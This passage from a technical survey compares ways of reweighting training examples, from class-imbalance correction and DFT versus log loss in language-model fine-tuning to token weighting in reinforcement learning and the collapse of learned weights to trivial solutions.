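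They also compared the methods on real data with small networks. One task was to predict which customers of a bank would open a term deposit, as about one in nine did. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of customers and 0.5 for a random one, was 0.928 without correction, 0.931 with reweighting and 0.952 with oversampling. In predicting California house prices, oversampling cut the mean squared error by 23% and reweighting cut it by 10–13%. The bank model trained for only five epochs, so its result reflects noise and is little evidence of what happens after interpolation. Smaller steps or larger batches should narrow the gap between the methods.

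### Pretraining and fine-tuning of language models

Language-model pretraining mostly uses each text once, so the model is not trained on a text repeatedly until it fits. In the runs of Sow and colleagues, the 300M model's average loss on held-out text was still about 3.1, a typical probability of 4.5% for the correct token. The same opening can also have many valid continuations. A model cannot give each of them probability 1, so it has to divide the probability among them, and the example weights affect how it does so.

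The theorems about interpolation therefore do not describe single-pass pretraining. This is an inference from their conditions, but it is consistent with the pretraining experiments of Sow and colleagues and of Li, Zhang and colleagues, in which weights mattered. The inference would be weaker if developers ran short of text and repeated the same data many times.

Fine-tuning comes closer to the sceptics' setting, because it repeats a small dataset. Byrd and Lipton ran the most direct test, fine-tuning BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect of extreme class weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, but people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four, so ordinary fine-tuning would stop while the weights still had an effect. They also removed weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation that is normally part of BERT's fine-tuning. Keeping it would probably have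 preserved more of the effect.

The 100-epoch figure may not carry over to SFT of today's much larger models, which may fit a small dataset in far fewer passes. If each question in the dataset has only one answer, a large enough model can in principle give every answer token a probability close to 1. It cannot do this when the same question has several different answers, so the weights would continue to matter however long training lasted. These last two points are inferences from the theory.

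Weights can matter at the usual length of fine-tuning, as the gap between SFT and DFT in Wu and colleagues' experiments shows. DFT is a partial exception to Zhai and colleagues' theorem because its weight on an unlikely token can fall close to zero, so the model may never fit some tokens.

The training loss is a better guide than the number of epochs to how much influence the weights still have. Under log loss, a weight w on one example has an effect of about ln w in logits, as in the two-point example, so a weight of 2 has an effect of 0.69. When the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, that token leads all the others combined by 4.6 in logits, and the weight's effect is 15% of that lead. At 0.9999, the lead is 9.2 and the effect is 7.5% of it. This estimate extends the linear theory to networks, and researchers could test it by fine-tuning the same model with different weights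 and comparing the results as the loss falls.

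## Whether a high loss marks a useful example or a faulty one

Weights still have an effect in language-model pretraining and in short fine-tuning runs, so anyone using them there must decide whether a high loss should raise or lower an example's weight. Two methods with reported gains use nearly the same measure of loss in opposite ways. LinUpper, the pretraining rule of Sow and colleagues, gives less weight to the lower-loss examples in each batch. *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) also compares each training answer's average token loss with the rest of its batch, but gives full weight to answers at or below the mean. An answer s standard deviations above the mean gets the weight exp(−s), which is 0.37 for one standard deviation and 0.14 for two.

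Zhou, Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that this may make too little use of answers that are correct but currently too hard for the model. After a warm-up, their method can therefore replace some answers whose loss stays high with answers the model writes itself. Whether this helps depends on why the loss was high. The method does not check the new answer, so it could replace a correct answer with an easier but wrong one.

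### Four causes of a high loss

| Cause | Example | Likely effect of extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| The example is rare | A waterbird photographed on land | Better predictions on similar inputs |
| The model has not learned it yet | A multiplication step, early in training | Faster learning of something it would learn anyway |
| The label is wrong | A dog labelled "cat" | Worse predictions on similar inputs |
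| The answer is unpredictable | The name of a character at the start of a story | No better predictions, and distorted probabilities |

More than one cause can apply to the same example. In all four cases, the model might give the label a probability of 0.1, for a log loss of 2.3. A weight computed from the loss alone would then be the same in each case, even if the method uses held-out data to learn how the weight depends on the loss, as Meta-Weight-Net does.

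Averaging over many labels does not solve the problem. If the true probabilities of the labels for some input are r₁, …, r_N and the model predicts p₁, …, p_N, the expected log loss is

−Σₖ rₖ ln pₖ = −Σₖ rₖ ln rₖ + Σₖ rₖ ln(rₖ/pₖ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the labels, which is the lowest expected loss any model can reach. The second is the KL divergence of the labels from the predictions, which the model can still reduce. The expected loss is 2.3 both for a fair ten-sided die that the model predicts perfectly and for a certain answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.1, but it is all entropy for the die and all KL divergence for the certain answer.

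Wrong labels and unpredictable ones can even produce identical training data. Suppose that 90% of a set of similar photographs are labelled "dog" and 10% are labelled "cat". The annotators may have mislabelled clear photographs of dogs, or the photographs may be too blurred to tell the animals apart, with a tenth of them really showing cats. The best-fitting model gives "cat" a probability of 0.1 in both cases, so nothing computed from its predictions can distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires outside information, such as a few labels known to be correct.

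With unpredictable labels, raising and lowering the weight of high-loss examples both do harm. Suppose that the weight on a label is a power of its predicted probability, pᵃ with a below 1, and that training treats it as a constant in the gradient. The gradients cancel when pₖ is proportional to rₖ · pₖᵃ, and therefore when

pₖ is proportional to rₖ^(1/(1−a))

When the true probabilities are 90% and 10%, ERM (a = 0) reproduces them exactly. The exponential weights from DRO with τ = 1 (a = −1) give 75% and 25%, and generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.5 (a = 0.5) gives 98.8% and 1.2%.

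### Strong and weak models

The best rule should depend on which cause of high loss is most common, and this varies with how much the model already knows. If it knows a subject well, few of its high losses come from things it has yet to learn, so faulty labels and arbitrary wording account for a larger share. Li, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2026) with 8 models and 27 benchmarks in 7 domains. They used generalised cross-entropy, but let its exponent, which they call α, go up to 10. The gradient on a token's own logit is largest when the token's probability p is α/(α + 1), which is 0.5 for DFT (α = 1) and 0.91 for α = 10.

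They measured how well a model knew a domain by the average probability it gave to the tokens of the training answers before fine-tuning. This average was 0.76 to 0.81 for two models in mathematics, about 0.5 in medicine, and about 0.01 for puzzles with words drawn in large letters made of text characters. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and ten medical ones, and the percentage of puzzles solved exactly.

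| Domain and model | Before training | Log loss | DFT (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 19.11 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Puzzles, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0 | 1.34 | 0 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 35.20 | 0 |

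DFT did much better than the log loss in mathematics, about as well in medicine, and solved no puzzles with any of the four models tried. It also made LLaMA-3.2-3B's puzzle answers less like the correct ones. Their similarity score fell from 41.89 to 2.43, while training with the log loss raised it to 44.39. The two were nearly tied in medicine overall, but the gap varied widely between benchmarks. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, DFT was 12.8 points better on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 10.1 points worse on one set of medical questions.

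Changing only the size of the model gave similar results. In general instruction tuning, answers from DFT-trained models won more of the direct comparisons as the Qwen2.5 model grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters. In mathematics, DFT's lead widened between 3 and 32 billion parameters. DFT also did better on code, but the log loss did better on instructions in languages with little training data.

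Li, Qiu and colleagues support these results with a theorem about the start of training. They measure success by the probability that a token sampled from the model matches the true one. A model counts as strong if its probabilities for the true token and the training token usually add up to at least 0.55, and as weak if it gives every token the same probability. In a simplified setting, they prove that DFT improves the strong model at least as fast as the log loss does, and that the opposite holds for the weak model.

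Suppose a strong model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. Under log loss, a small step on a training example labelled with the wrong token lowers the right token's probability nine times as much as a step on a correct example raises it, so one faulty label undoes nine correct ones. DFT weights the faulty example by 0.1 and the correct one by 0.9, which makes the two effects equal. If a weak model instead spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, a correct label raises the right token's probability 99 times as much as a faulty one lowers it. DFT then gives every example the same weight, 0.01, so it makes every step 100 times smaller without changing this ratio.

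In this example, the weak model's only problem with DFT is that it learns slowly, which a larger step size could correct. But once the model has learned some tokens, DFT, like MAE, gives them much more influence on the updates than the rest, which may explain the worse results on the puzzles.

Another experiment gives reason to doubt that DFT helps strong models by ignoring faulty tokens. When Li, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without the 10% of tokens to which it assigned the lowest probability, most of the log loss's disadvantage disappeared, as expected if those tokens were noise. But accuracy was highest when they trained it on only the 10% with the highest probability. The model presumably had little left to learn from these tokens, so the gain more plausibly came from sharper predictions.

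Model strength also doesn't explain every result. Diao and colleagues found that three capable models did worse in mathematics with DFT than with ordinary SFT. The average probability is an imperfect measure of strength too, because a model can be confident and wrong, as Li, Qiu and colleagues point out.

### How difficulty and the amount of data interact

The amount and difficulty of the training data may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a problem's difficulty by the length of its worked solution. A large model solved problems with longer solutions less often, which supports this measure. They divided three datasets into easy, medium and hard thirds and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each third. The third that gave the highest accuracy varied between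 datasets. In one mathematics dataset, the medium third gave 68.3% accuracy and the other two about 61%. In another, the easy third was best, at 71.7%, and the hard third worst, at 69.0%.

The next experiment varied difficulty and quantity together, using seven ranges of solution length and between 1,000 and 128,000 problems. The best difficulty rose with the quantity of data. In a separate dataset, removing the 10% of problems with the longest solutions improved accuracy when there was little data but lowered it when there was a lot. Removing the shortest 10% made little difference with small datasets but helped with large ones.

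Liu and colleagues used a program that generates school arithmetic problems with a chosen number of operations. They trained a model on problems with 2 to 8 operations, then fine-tuned it on problems of one difficulty and tested it on problems with 2 to 20 operations. Fine-tuning on easy problems improved its results on easy tests and worsened them on hard ones. Fine-tuning on a small set of very hard problems worsened its results at every difficulty, even though the training loss had converged.

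They explain this with an upper bound on the expected test loss. Leaving out some small terms, it is

training loss + C √(K / (2n)) + C · D

where C is the largest possible loss and n the number of training examples. K is the KL divergence that measures how far fine-tuning moves the model from its starting point, and D is the distance between the training and test distributions. Harder training problems can reduce D when the test contains hard problems, but they may also require larger changes to the model and so increase K. Quadrupling the data halves the term with K if K stays the same, and leaves D unchanged, so hard problems become more worthwhile as data accumulate. Liu and colleagues note that the bound itself does not imply that harder data increase K.

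In the same arithmetic experiments, DFT was less sensitive to difficulty than SFT. It did better when the problems were too hard for the amount of data, but it stopped improving sooner, and SFT overtook it once there was enough. This comparison used one model and only synthetic problems. A program generated the solutions by fixed rules, so wrong labels can't explain why the hard problems made the model worse. Even a correct example that the model has not yet learned can harm its performance if there are too few others like it.

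### The dispute in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train models to reason by reinforcement learning disagree in a similar way about low-probability tokens. In this training, the model writes several answers to each question and a program checks them. GRPO, a widely used method, gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The advantage multiplies the gradient of every token in the answer, so training makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely.

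The reward therefore provides information that SFT lacks. A surprising token in a rewarded answer is at least part of an answer that worked, although the token itself may have been irrelevant to that success.

Yang and colleagues tested how much low-probability tokens determine these updates. When they updated only tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of all tokens changed in nearly the same pattern as in a full update. Tokens with a probability above 0.75 changed more in this experiment than when only those tokens were updated. In a full update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 with a positive advantage became more likely, although training should have increased the probability of all of them.

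To reduce this interference, Yang and colleagues multiplied each token's advantage by αp + (1 − α), where p is the token's probability. They also tried updating the tokens with probabilities below 0.5 first and the others afterwards. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the reweighting improved a model with 3 billion parameters by 35.9% relative to GRPO, the ordered updates by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. In mathematics the gains were only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Leaving out the high-probability tokens made GRPO worse on the puzzles.

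Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, recommend the opposite, giving unlikely tokens more weight. They found that reinforcement learning most increases the probability of tokens that start out unlikely. When they prevented the model from sampling its least likely tokens during training, accuracy dropped substantially, even if those tokens together had only 5% of the probability. They therefore multiply each token's advantage by 1 + α(1 − p), where p is the token's probability.

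The two rules assign fairly similar weights. In mathematics, Yang and colleagues give the least likely tokens 0.9 times the weight of the most likely ones, and Huang and colleagues give them 1.1 or 1.2 times. By contrast, DFT gives a token with a probability of 0.01 about a hundredth of the weight of a token with a probability of 1. Huang and colleagues compared their rule with Yang and colleagues' on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, as the baseline.

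| Weight on unlikely tokens | Average accuracy on three benchmarks | Problems with at least one correct answer in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (DAPO) | 42.12% | 57.86% |
| Lower | 43.11% | 53.63% |
| Higher | 43.75% | 62.33% |

Both rules raised average accuracy by similar amounts. They differed more in how often the model found at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, which depends on how varied its answers are. However, the runs with lower weights also used a tighter limit on each update, and Huang and colleagues attribute part of the loss of variety to that limit.

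This limit, called clipping, is central to a proposed explanation of such conflicts. Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so training often makes several updates with the same batch of answers. The model changes after each update, and GRPO measures this change as the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. If a token in a good answer has a ratio above an upper limit, often about 1.2 to 1.28, it contributes nothing to the update. A token in a bad answer contributes nothing if its ratio is below a lower limit.

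Unlikely tokens reach these limits sooner. If a token's logit rises by 0.5 and the others stay the same, the ratio changes as follows.

| Probability when sampled | New probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.994 | 1.004 |

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* derives that, for small changes, the variance of the ratio is proportional to (1 − p)², and its measurements agree closely. With two updates per batch, little clipping occurs and unlikely tokens dominate. With sixteen updates, clipping removes many of the unlikely tokens, and likelier ones dominate. The paper uses this difference to reconcile the findings of Yang and colleagues, who made two updates per batch, with those of *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025). In that paper, Shenzhi Wang and colleagues made sixteen updates per batch and reported gains from updating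 only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy, which often have low probabilities.

The paper's experiments support this only in part. They measured average accuracy on six benchmarks after training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with each method at both numbers of updates.

| Method | 2 updates per batch | 16 updates per batch |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 38.70% | 35.97% |
| Lower weight on unlikely tokens | 33.42% | 26.47% |
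| Only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy | 35.41% | 35.02% |
| Clipping limits adapted to token probability | 39.86% | 38.66% |

Consistent with the explanation, lowering the weight of unlikely tokens did much more harm with sixteen updates than with two. But under the same explanation, it should have done better than the high-entropy rule with two updates, and it did worse. Neither rule beat DAPO in either setting. Lowering the weight of unlikely tokens did beat DAPO at answering questions about tables with two updates, by 0.5 and 1.2 points on two model sizes.

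The explanation also only partly accounts for the results of Huang and colleagues. They made sixteen updates per batch, where raising the weight of unlikely tokens could make up for what clipping removes, but lowering it also beat equal weighting on average accuracy. The number of updates clearly affects which tokens influence training, but it does not yet predict which weighting rule will work best. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* proposes adapting the clipping limits to allow more variation for groups of tokens whose ratios vary more. This method did best in 15 of 18 comparisons, which suggests that many of the unlikely tokens that clipping normally removes are useful.

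### Adding a second signal

Outside reinforcement learning, there is usually no reward that measures whether an answer worked, so some methods combine the loss with another measurement. The table shows what one would typically expect for each cause of high loss.

| Cause | Entropy of the prediction | Loss minus the loss of a model trained on held-out data | Distance to trusted examples with the same label |
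|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Low or high | High if the held-out data contain similar examples | Small if the trusted set contains similar examples |
| Not yet learned | Usually high | High | Usually small |
| Wrong label | Usually low | Negative | Large |
| Unpredictable | High | Near zero | Usually small |

Entropy is the easiest of the three to obtain because it needs no extra data. When the loss is high, low entropy means the model confidently expected a different answer. The label may be wrong, or the example may be a rare exception to a pattern the model relies on too much. This is why EAFT and RankTuner can treat the same confident disagreement in opposite ways. High entropy doesn't separate unpredictable answers from answers the model hasn't learned yet either, since an untrained model is uncertain about everything.

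RHO-loss, an influential method from 2022, compares two models. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues introduced it in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*. Let D be the data that a model has already learned from and H a held-out set. For an ideal learner that follows Bayes' rule, adding example i to D changes the log probability of the held-out labels by

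ln P(H | D, i) − ln P(H | D) = ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, D, H) − ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, D)

The right-hand side is the current loss on example i minus the loss it would have if the learner had also seen the held-out data. RHO-loss approximates this second loss with a separate model trained only on the held-out data, and trains on the examples with the largest difference.

Suppose the current loss is 2.3 for every example. If the held-out model gives the label of an unlearned example a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.1 and the difference is 2.2. For a roll of the ten-sided die, both losses are 2.3 and the difference is zero. A wrong label to which the held-out model gives a probability of 0.01 has a difference of −2.3. But a rare example can also have a difference of −2.3 if the held-out set contains nothing like it. RHO-loss can favour wrong labels when the held-out set contains the same systematic mistake,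 because the held-out model then predicts them well.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does not use the loss to choose weights. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, has birds placed on land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. Such a model has a high loss both on waterbirds shown on land and on landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds.

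Their method needs a small trusted set with correct labels and known backgrounds. From it they build a reference distribution made up mainly of the rare combinations, here waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Optimal transport then finds the cheapest way to turn the training distribution into the reference distribution. Moving weight from one image to another costs the squared distance between their features in a pretrained network, and the method allows moves only between images with the same label. The solution gives each training example a score fᵢ, which measures how much the total cost would rise if the example had more weight. The example weights are

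wᵢ = exp(−fᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−fⱼ/τ)

If a class had only one reference image, fᵢ would be the squared distance to it plus a constant. With τ = 4, an image at distance 1 would then get 7.4 times the weight of one at distance 3. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" tends to be far from the reference waterbirds, so it gets little weight however high its loss is. On the original Waterbirds data, waterbirds on land got 10.2 times the uniform weight on average, and landbirds on land got 0.31 times.

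Jo and colleagues then flipped a share of the training labels at random and measured accuracy on the worst group. They compared their method with group DRO, AFR and KNN-RAD. AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that a first model predicts badly, and KNN-RAD corrects labels using similar examples.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 30% flipped | CelebA, no added noise | CelebA, 30% flipped |
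|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| Optimal transport | 90.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

Without added noise, group DRO did about as well as optimal transport, so high loss was a useful guide when most labels were right. With 30% of the labels flipped, both loss-based methods fell by more than 20 points on each dataset. The difference was even larger when only labels in the rare groups were flipped. With 60% of those labels flipped, optimal transport reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and KNN-RAD reached 7.5%, because most of the similar examples KNN-RAD relied on were then mislabelled too.

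The method relies on people to specify in advance which groups are rare and what correct examples of them look like. It computes the weights before training, so they cannot adjust to what the model has learned, and an ambiguous image close to the reference set can still get a large weight. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when the reference set lacks a whole group. Examples from that group could be far from every reference image with their label and so lose weight, as mislabelled examples do.

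## How weights collapse to trivial solutions and what prevents it

A method that chooses weights by optimising an objective can underweight one group of examples or, worse, reach a trivial solution, which is a weighting that satisfies the objective but discards most or all of the data. Three examples with losses of 0.1, 1 and 3 can show how this happens.

If the weights only have to be non-negative, setting them all to zero minimises Σ wᵢℓᵢ, and the model learns nothing. Requiring the weights to sum to one rules this out, but minimising then puts all the weight on the example with the lowest loss. Maximising over the weights, as DRO does, puts it all on the example with the highest loss. This happens because the weighted loss is linear in the weights, so shifting weight from one example to another improves the objective at a constant rate until one example has all the weight.

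Each successive transfer of weight adds more to a KL penalty than the one before. This penalty produces the exponential weights derived earlier, with τ setting how strongly it penalises departures from equal weights.

| Rule | Weights for losses 0.1, 1 and 3 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise, no constraint on the sum | 0, 0, 0 | Undefined |
| Minimise, weights sum to one | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
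| Maximise, weights sum to one | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Maximise with a KL penalty, τ = 1 | 0.05, 0.11, 0.84 | 1.4 |
| Maximise with a KL penalty, τ = 10 | 0.29, 0.32, 0.39 | 2.95 |

A penalty therefore prevents collapse only if τ is large enough compared with the differences between the losses. Dividing all three losses by ten has the same effect on the weights as raising τ from 1 to 10, so a fixed τ gives more even weights if training lowers all the losses by the same factor, but an outlier whose loss stays high keeps most of the weight.

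### Weights that vanish or inflate

The method of Ren and colleagues gives zero weight to any example whose gradient points away from the held-out gradient. When this happens to every example in a batch, rescaling the weights to sum to one would divide zero by zero, so Ren and colleagues add 1 to the denominator, and the batch has no effect on the model. Rescaling can also give all the weight to one example. In a batch of 100, this happens if only one example's gradient has a positive dot product with the held-out gradient, however small the product is.

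Self-paced learning avoids all-zero weights by giving a reward of 1/K for each included example, so it includes only examples whose loss is below 1/K. If 1/K were below 0.1, it would still leave out all three examples above.

The risk is less obvious when the model being trained determines the weights. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, study learning from logged decisions, such as which advertisement a website showed and whether the visitor clicked. The log gives the loss δᵢ only for the decision yᵢ that the old system took on input xᵢ, with probability pᵢ. The standard estimate of how well a new policy h would do is

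(1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ · h(yᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ

This is importance weighting, except that training the policy h also changes the weights. If all the losses are positive, h can reduce the estimate to zero by never taking the logged decisions. If they are all negative, h can push the estimate far below any possible loss by making the logged decisions as likely as it can. Swaminathan and Joachims call both failures propensity overfitting.

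Their example has k inputs and k possible decisions, and the old system chose at random. The right decision for an input has a loss of −2 and every other decision −1, so no policy can have an average loss below −2. Suppose k is 100 and no input occurs twice in the log. A policy that repeats every logged decision gives each example a weight of 100, so its estimated loss is −100 or lower, although most of those decisions were wrong. Adding 2 to every loss does not change which policy is best, but the losses become 0 and 1, and every policy that avoids the logged decisions then gets an estimate of 0, the same as the best policy.

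Swaminathan and Joachims found the same failures in real data. On TMC, a dataset in which each item can have up to 22 labels, the weights should average 1, but they averaged 0.000 after training with positive losses and 2.802 after training with negative ones. The policy trained with positive losses got an average of 17.3 labels wrong per item, and the one trained with negative losses got 2.15 wrong, compared with 3.44 for the old system. The training method already capped the weights and penalised the variance of the estimate, but these measures did not prevent the failures.

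Their remedy, self-normalisation, divides the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The estimate is then a weighted average of the logged losses, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. On TMC, the weights averaged 0.94 whether the losses were positive or negative, and the errors were 2.08 and 2.07.

Self-normalisation does not stop a policy from concentrating on the few records with the lowest losses, just as weights required to sum to one all go to the easiest of the three examples. When Swaminathan and Joachims kept the normalisation but dropped the variance penalty, the error on TMC rose to 3.61, slightly higher than the old system's.

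Self-normalisation also relies on the weights having an expected value of 1. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a setting where this fails because the new policy can put probability on decisions outside the old system's range. This shrinks the sum of the weights and raises the estimated reward, so training favours policies that move away from the data.

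Image generation has similar problems. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into images and a critic scores how realistic they look. In *Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs*, Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2021) add a network that weights the generator's random inputs so that those leading to poor images become rarer. They train this network to maximise the average of the weight times the critic's score. Zero weights are best for this objective if all the scores are negative, while larger weights always increase it if all the scores are positive.

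Weights that are forced to average 1 can still collapse. Issenhuth and colleagues prove that such a weighting can get as close as possible to the training set by putting all its weight on isolated draws, those whose images are nearest to the training images. The weighting network could therefore learn to produce little variety.

Their final objective deals with each failure separately. It subtracts the lowest score in the batch from every score, so that zero weights no longer have an advantage. It also adds penalties when the average weight differs from 1 and when any weight exceeds a cap m. A higher cap increases the computation needed to generate each image, because the method accepts a draw with probability w/m and so keeps one draw in m on average. With a cap of 3, it discards about two thirds of the draws.

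### Half of the data at double weight

A cap limits how concentrated the weights can become, but they may still concentrate as much as it allows. The convergence theorem of Sow and colleagues supports putting more weight on high-loss examples, with no weight above 2/n. The term δ in its bound is linear in the weights, like the objective for the three losses. Moving weight to an example with a larger gap between its current and best loss always reduces δ. δ is therefore smallest when each example in the half of the data with the highest losses has a weight of 2/n and the rest have zero. With three examples, the cap is 2/3 and the weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

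Sow and colleagues call this solution trivial and say that it performs poorly in practice. Its effective sample size is n/2, which would not look alarming on its own, even though every easy example has zero weight. With many passes over the data, an example can return when its loss becomes relatively high again, but in single-pass pretraining a text with zero weight is wasted. A KL penalty on the weights prevents this by giving every text some weight.

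### When weights change faster than the model

Weights can also collapse when the objective has a good solution, because of how practical algorithms search for it. In *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, Ivanova and Ablin (2023) analyse the two-level problem of choosing weights that sum to one to minimise the held-out loss of the model trained with them. They prove that importance weights solve this problem if the distributions are continuous and the training distribution covers the target.

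The derivative of the held-out loss with respect to wᵢ is −aᵢ, where

aᵢ = gᵢ · H_w⁻¹ g_v

Here g_v is the held-out gradient and H_w is the Hessian of the weighted training loss. aᵢ measures how well example i's gradient aligns with g_v, after adjusting for the curvature given by H_w. Each update multiplies wᵢ by exp(ηaᵢ), where η is the step size for the weights, and then rescales the weights to sum to one.

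An exact algorithm would have to train the model to its minimum before every weight update, so practical algorithms alternate between one step on the parameters and one on the weights. They compute aᵢ as if the current parameters were already at the minimum.

Ivanova and Ablin compare the exact and alternating algorithms on a small regression problem. The training data form two clusters, each with its own linear relation between input and output, and the held-out data come only from the first cluster. With equal weights, the fitted model falls between the two relations and matches neither. The best weights are equal within the first cluster and zero in the second. The exact algorithm gets close to these weights, but the alternating one leaves only a few examples with non-zero weights, so its estimate depends on the noise in those few points.

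To see why, suppose that the parameters stay fixed while the weights change, and that all examples have the same Hessian. The alignments are then constant, and after k updates the ratio of two weights that started equal is

wᵢ / wⱼ = exp(ηk(aᵢ − aⱼ))

With η = 0.1 and alignments of 1.0 and 0.9, the ratio of the two examples' weights is 2.7 after 100 updates and about 22,000 after 1,000. Even a small advantage eventually gives one example all the weight, although the others in its cluster are nearly as useful.

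If the Hessians differ, the weights can settle only where all examples with nonzero weight have the same alignment. All the alignments depend on the single vector H_w⁻¹g_v, which has one component per model parameter. For data in general position, such a vector can equalise at most as many alignments as it has components. If the weights settle, a model with two parameters therefore has at most two examples with nonzero weight, however large the dataset. Ivanova and Ablin could not prove that the weights always settle, and in some simulations the weights kept oscillating.

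In real training, the parameters change too. As the model fits the held-out data better, g_v shrinks, which shrinks the alignments, and the weights stop separating. This prevents collapse only if the model learns quickly enough. Ivanova and Ablin prove that the alternating algorithm follows the exact one when the weights change much more slowly than the parameters. If the weights change much faster than the parameters, the model trains on weights that have already collapsed.

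Another run of the regression problem, with 500 training points, shows the same delay. Between iterations 1,000 and 5,000, the weights were concentrated on the right cluster but still spread over many points, so a model fully trained on them would have worked well. The actual parameters lagged behind, and by the time they caught up, few points still had weight. This run used ordinary gradient descent on a different parametrisation of the weights, so the collapse does not require the multiplicative update.

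Ivanova and Ablin then trained a linear classifier on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, 90% of them with wrong labels. They varied the ratio of the step size for the weights to the step size for the parameters, and ran each setting for 12,000 iterations.

| Ratio of step sizes | Weights at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | Almost unchanged | About 10% |
| 0.1 to 100 | Spread over the correctly labelled images | Close to training on the 800 correct images alone |
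| Much larger | On very few images, in the extreme case one | Lower |

Training was about 1,000 times slower at a ratio of 0.1 than at a ratio of 100, so although the usable range looks wide, the fastest good setting is close to those at which the weights collapse. Even when only one image still had weight, accuracy was much better than that image alone could provide, because the model had learned from the others before they lost their weight.

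The limit on the number of weighted examples explains little here because the classifier has nearly as many parameters as there are images, and the limit doesn't constrain large networks at all. The more general reason to expect collapse is that small advantages grow exponentially. This fits the results of Du and colleagues, in which one example received up to a quarter of a batch's weight. Ivanova and Ablin also assume in their proofs that the training loss has a single minimum for each weighting, which is not true of neural networks.

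### Weights that reinforce themselves

Favouring high losses tends to correct itself, because an example with more weight is soon better predicted and then loses weight. Favouring low losses tends to reinforce itself, because an example with more weight is better predicted and then gains even more. If all the weight goes to whichever value has the lower loss, the result for the five measurements used earlier, four of 0 and one of 10, depends on where training starts. From θ = 2, training moves to 0 and the 10 never regains any weight, while from θ = 6 it moves to 10 and ignores the zeros.

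DFT is gentler, but it has the same feedback, since it weights each token by the model's current probability. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* works out where this leads. Suppose that a certain text continues with word A in 60% of the training data and with word B in 40%, while the model starts with 20% for A and 80% for B. Let r(v) be the share of word v in the data and p_k(v) the model's probability for it after k rounds. With the weights fixed at p_k, the weighted loss is

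−Σᵥ r(v) p_k(v) ln p(v)

and the probabilities that minimise it are proportional to r(v) p_k(v). Repeating this k times from the starting probabilities p₀ gives

p_k(v) proportional to p₀(v) · r(v)ᵏ

The ratio of A to B starts at 0.25 and grows by a factor of 1.5 each round. In the limit, all the probability goes to the most common continuation in the data, provided that it has no ties and its starting probability was above zero.

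| Training method | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60% | 40% |
| DFT after 4 rounds | 56% | 44% |
| DFT after 10 rounds | 94% | 6% |
| DFT in the limit | 100% | 0% |
| Weights from the frozen starting model | 27% | 73% |
| DFT with a KL anchor, coefficient 0.1 | 65% | 35% |
| DFT with a KL anchor, coefficient 0.05 | 81% | 19% |

The derivation assumes that each round reaches its minimum before the weights change. Real training does not do this, but the end point does not depend on it, because DFT's gradient is the gradient of −p. The average of −p over the data is −(0.6 p_A + 0.4 p_B), which is lowest when A has all the probability.

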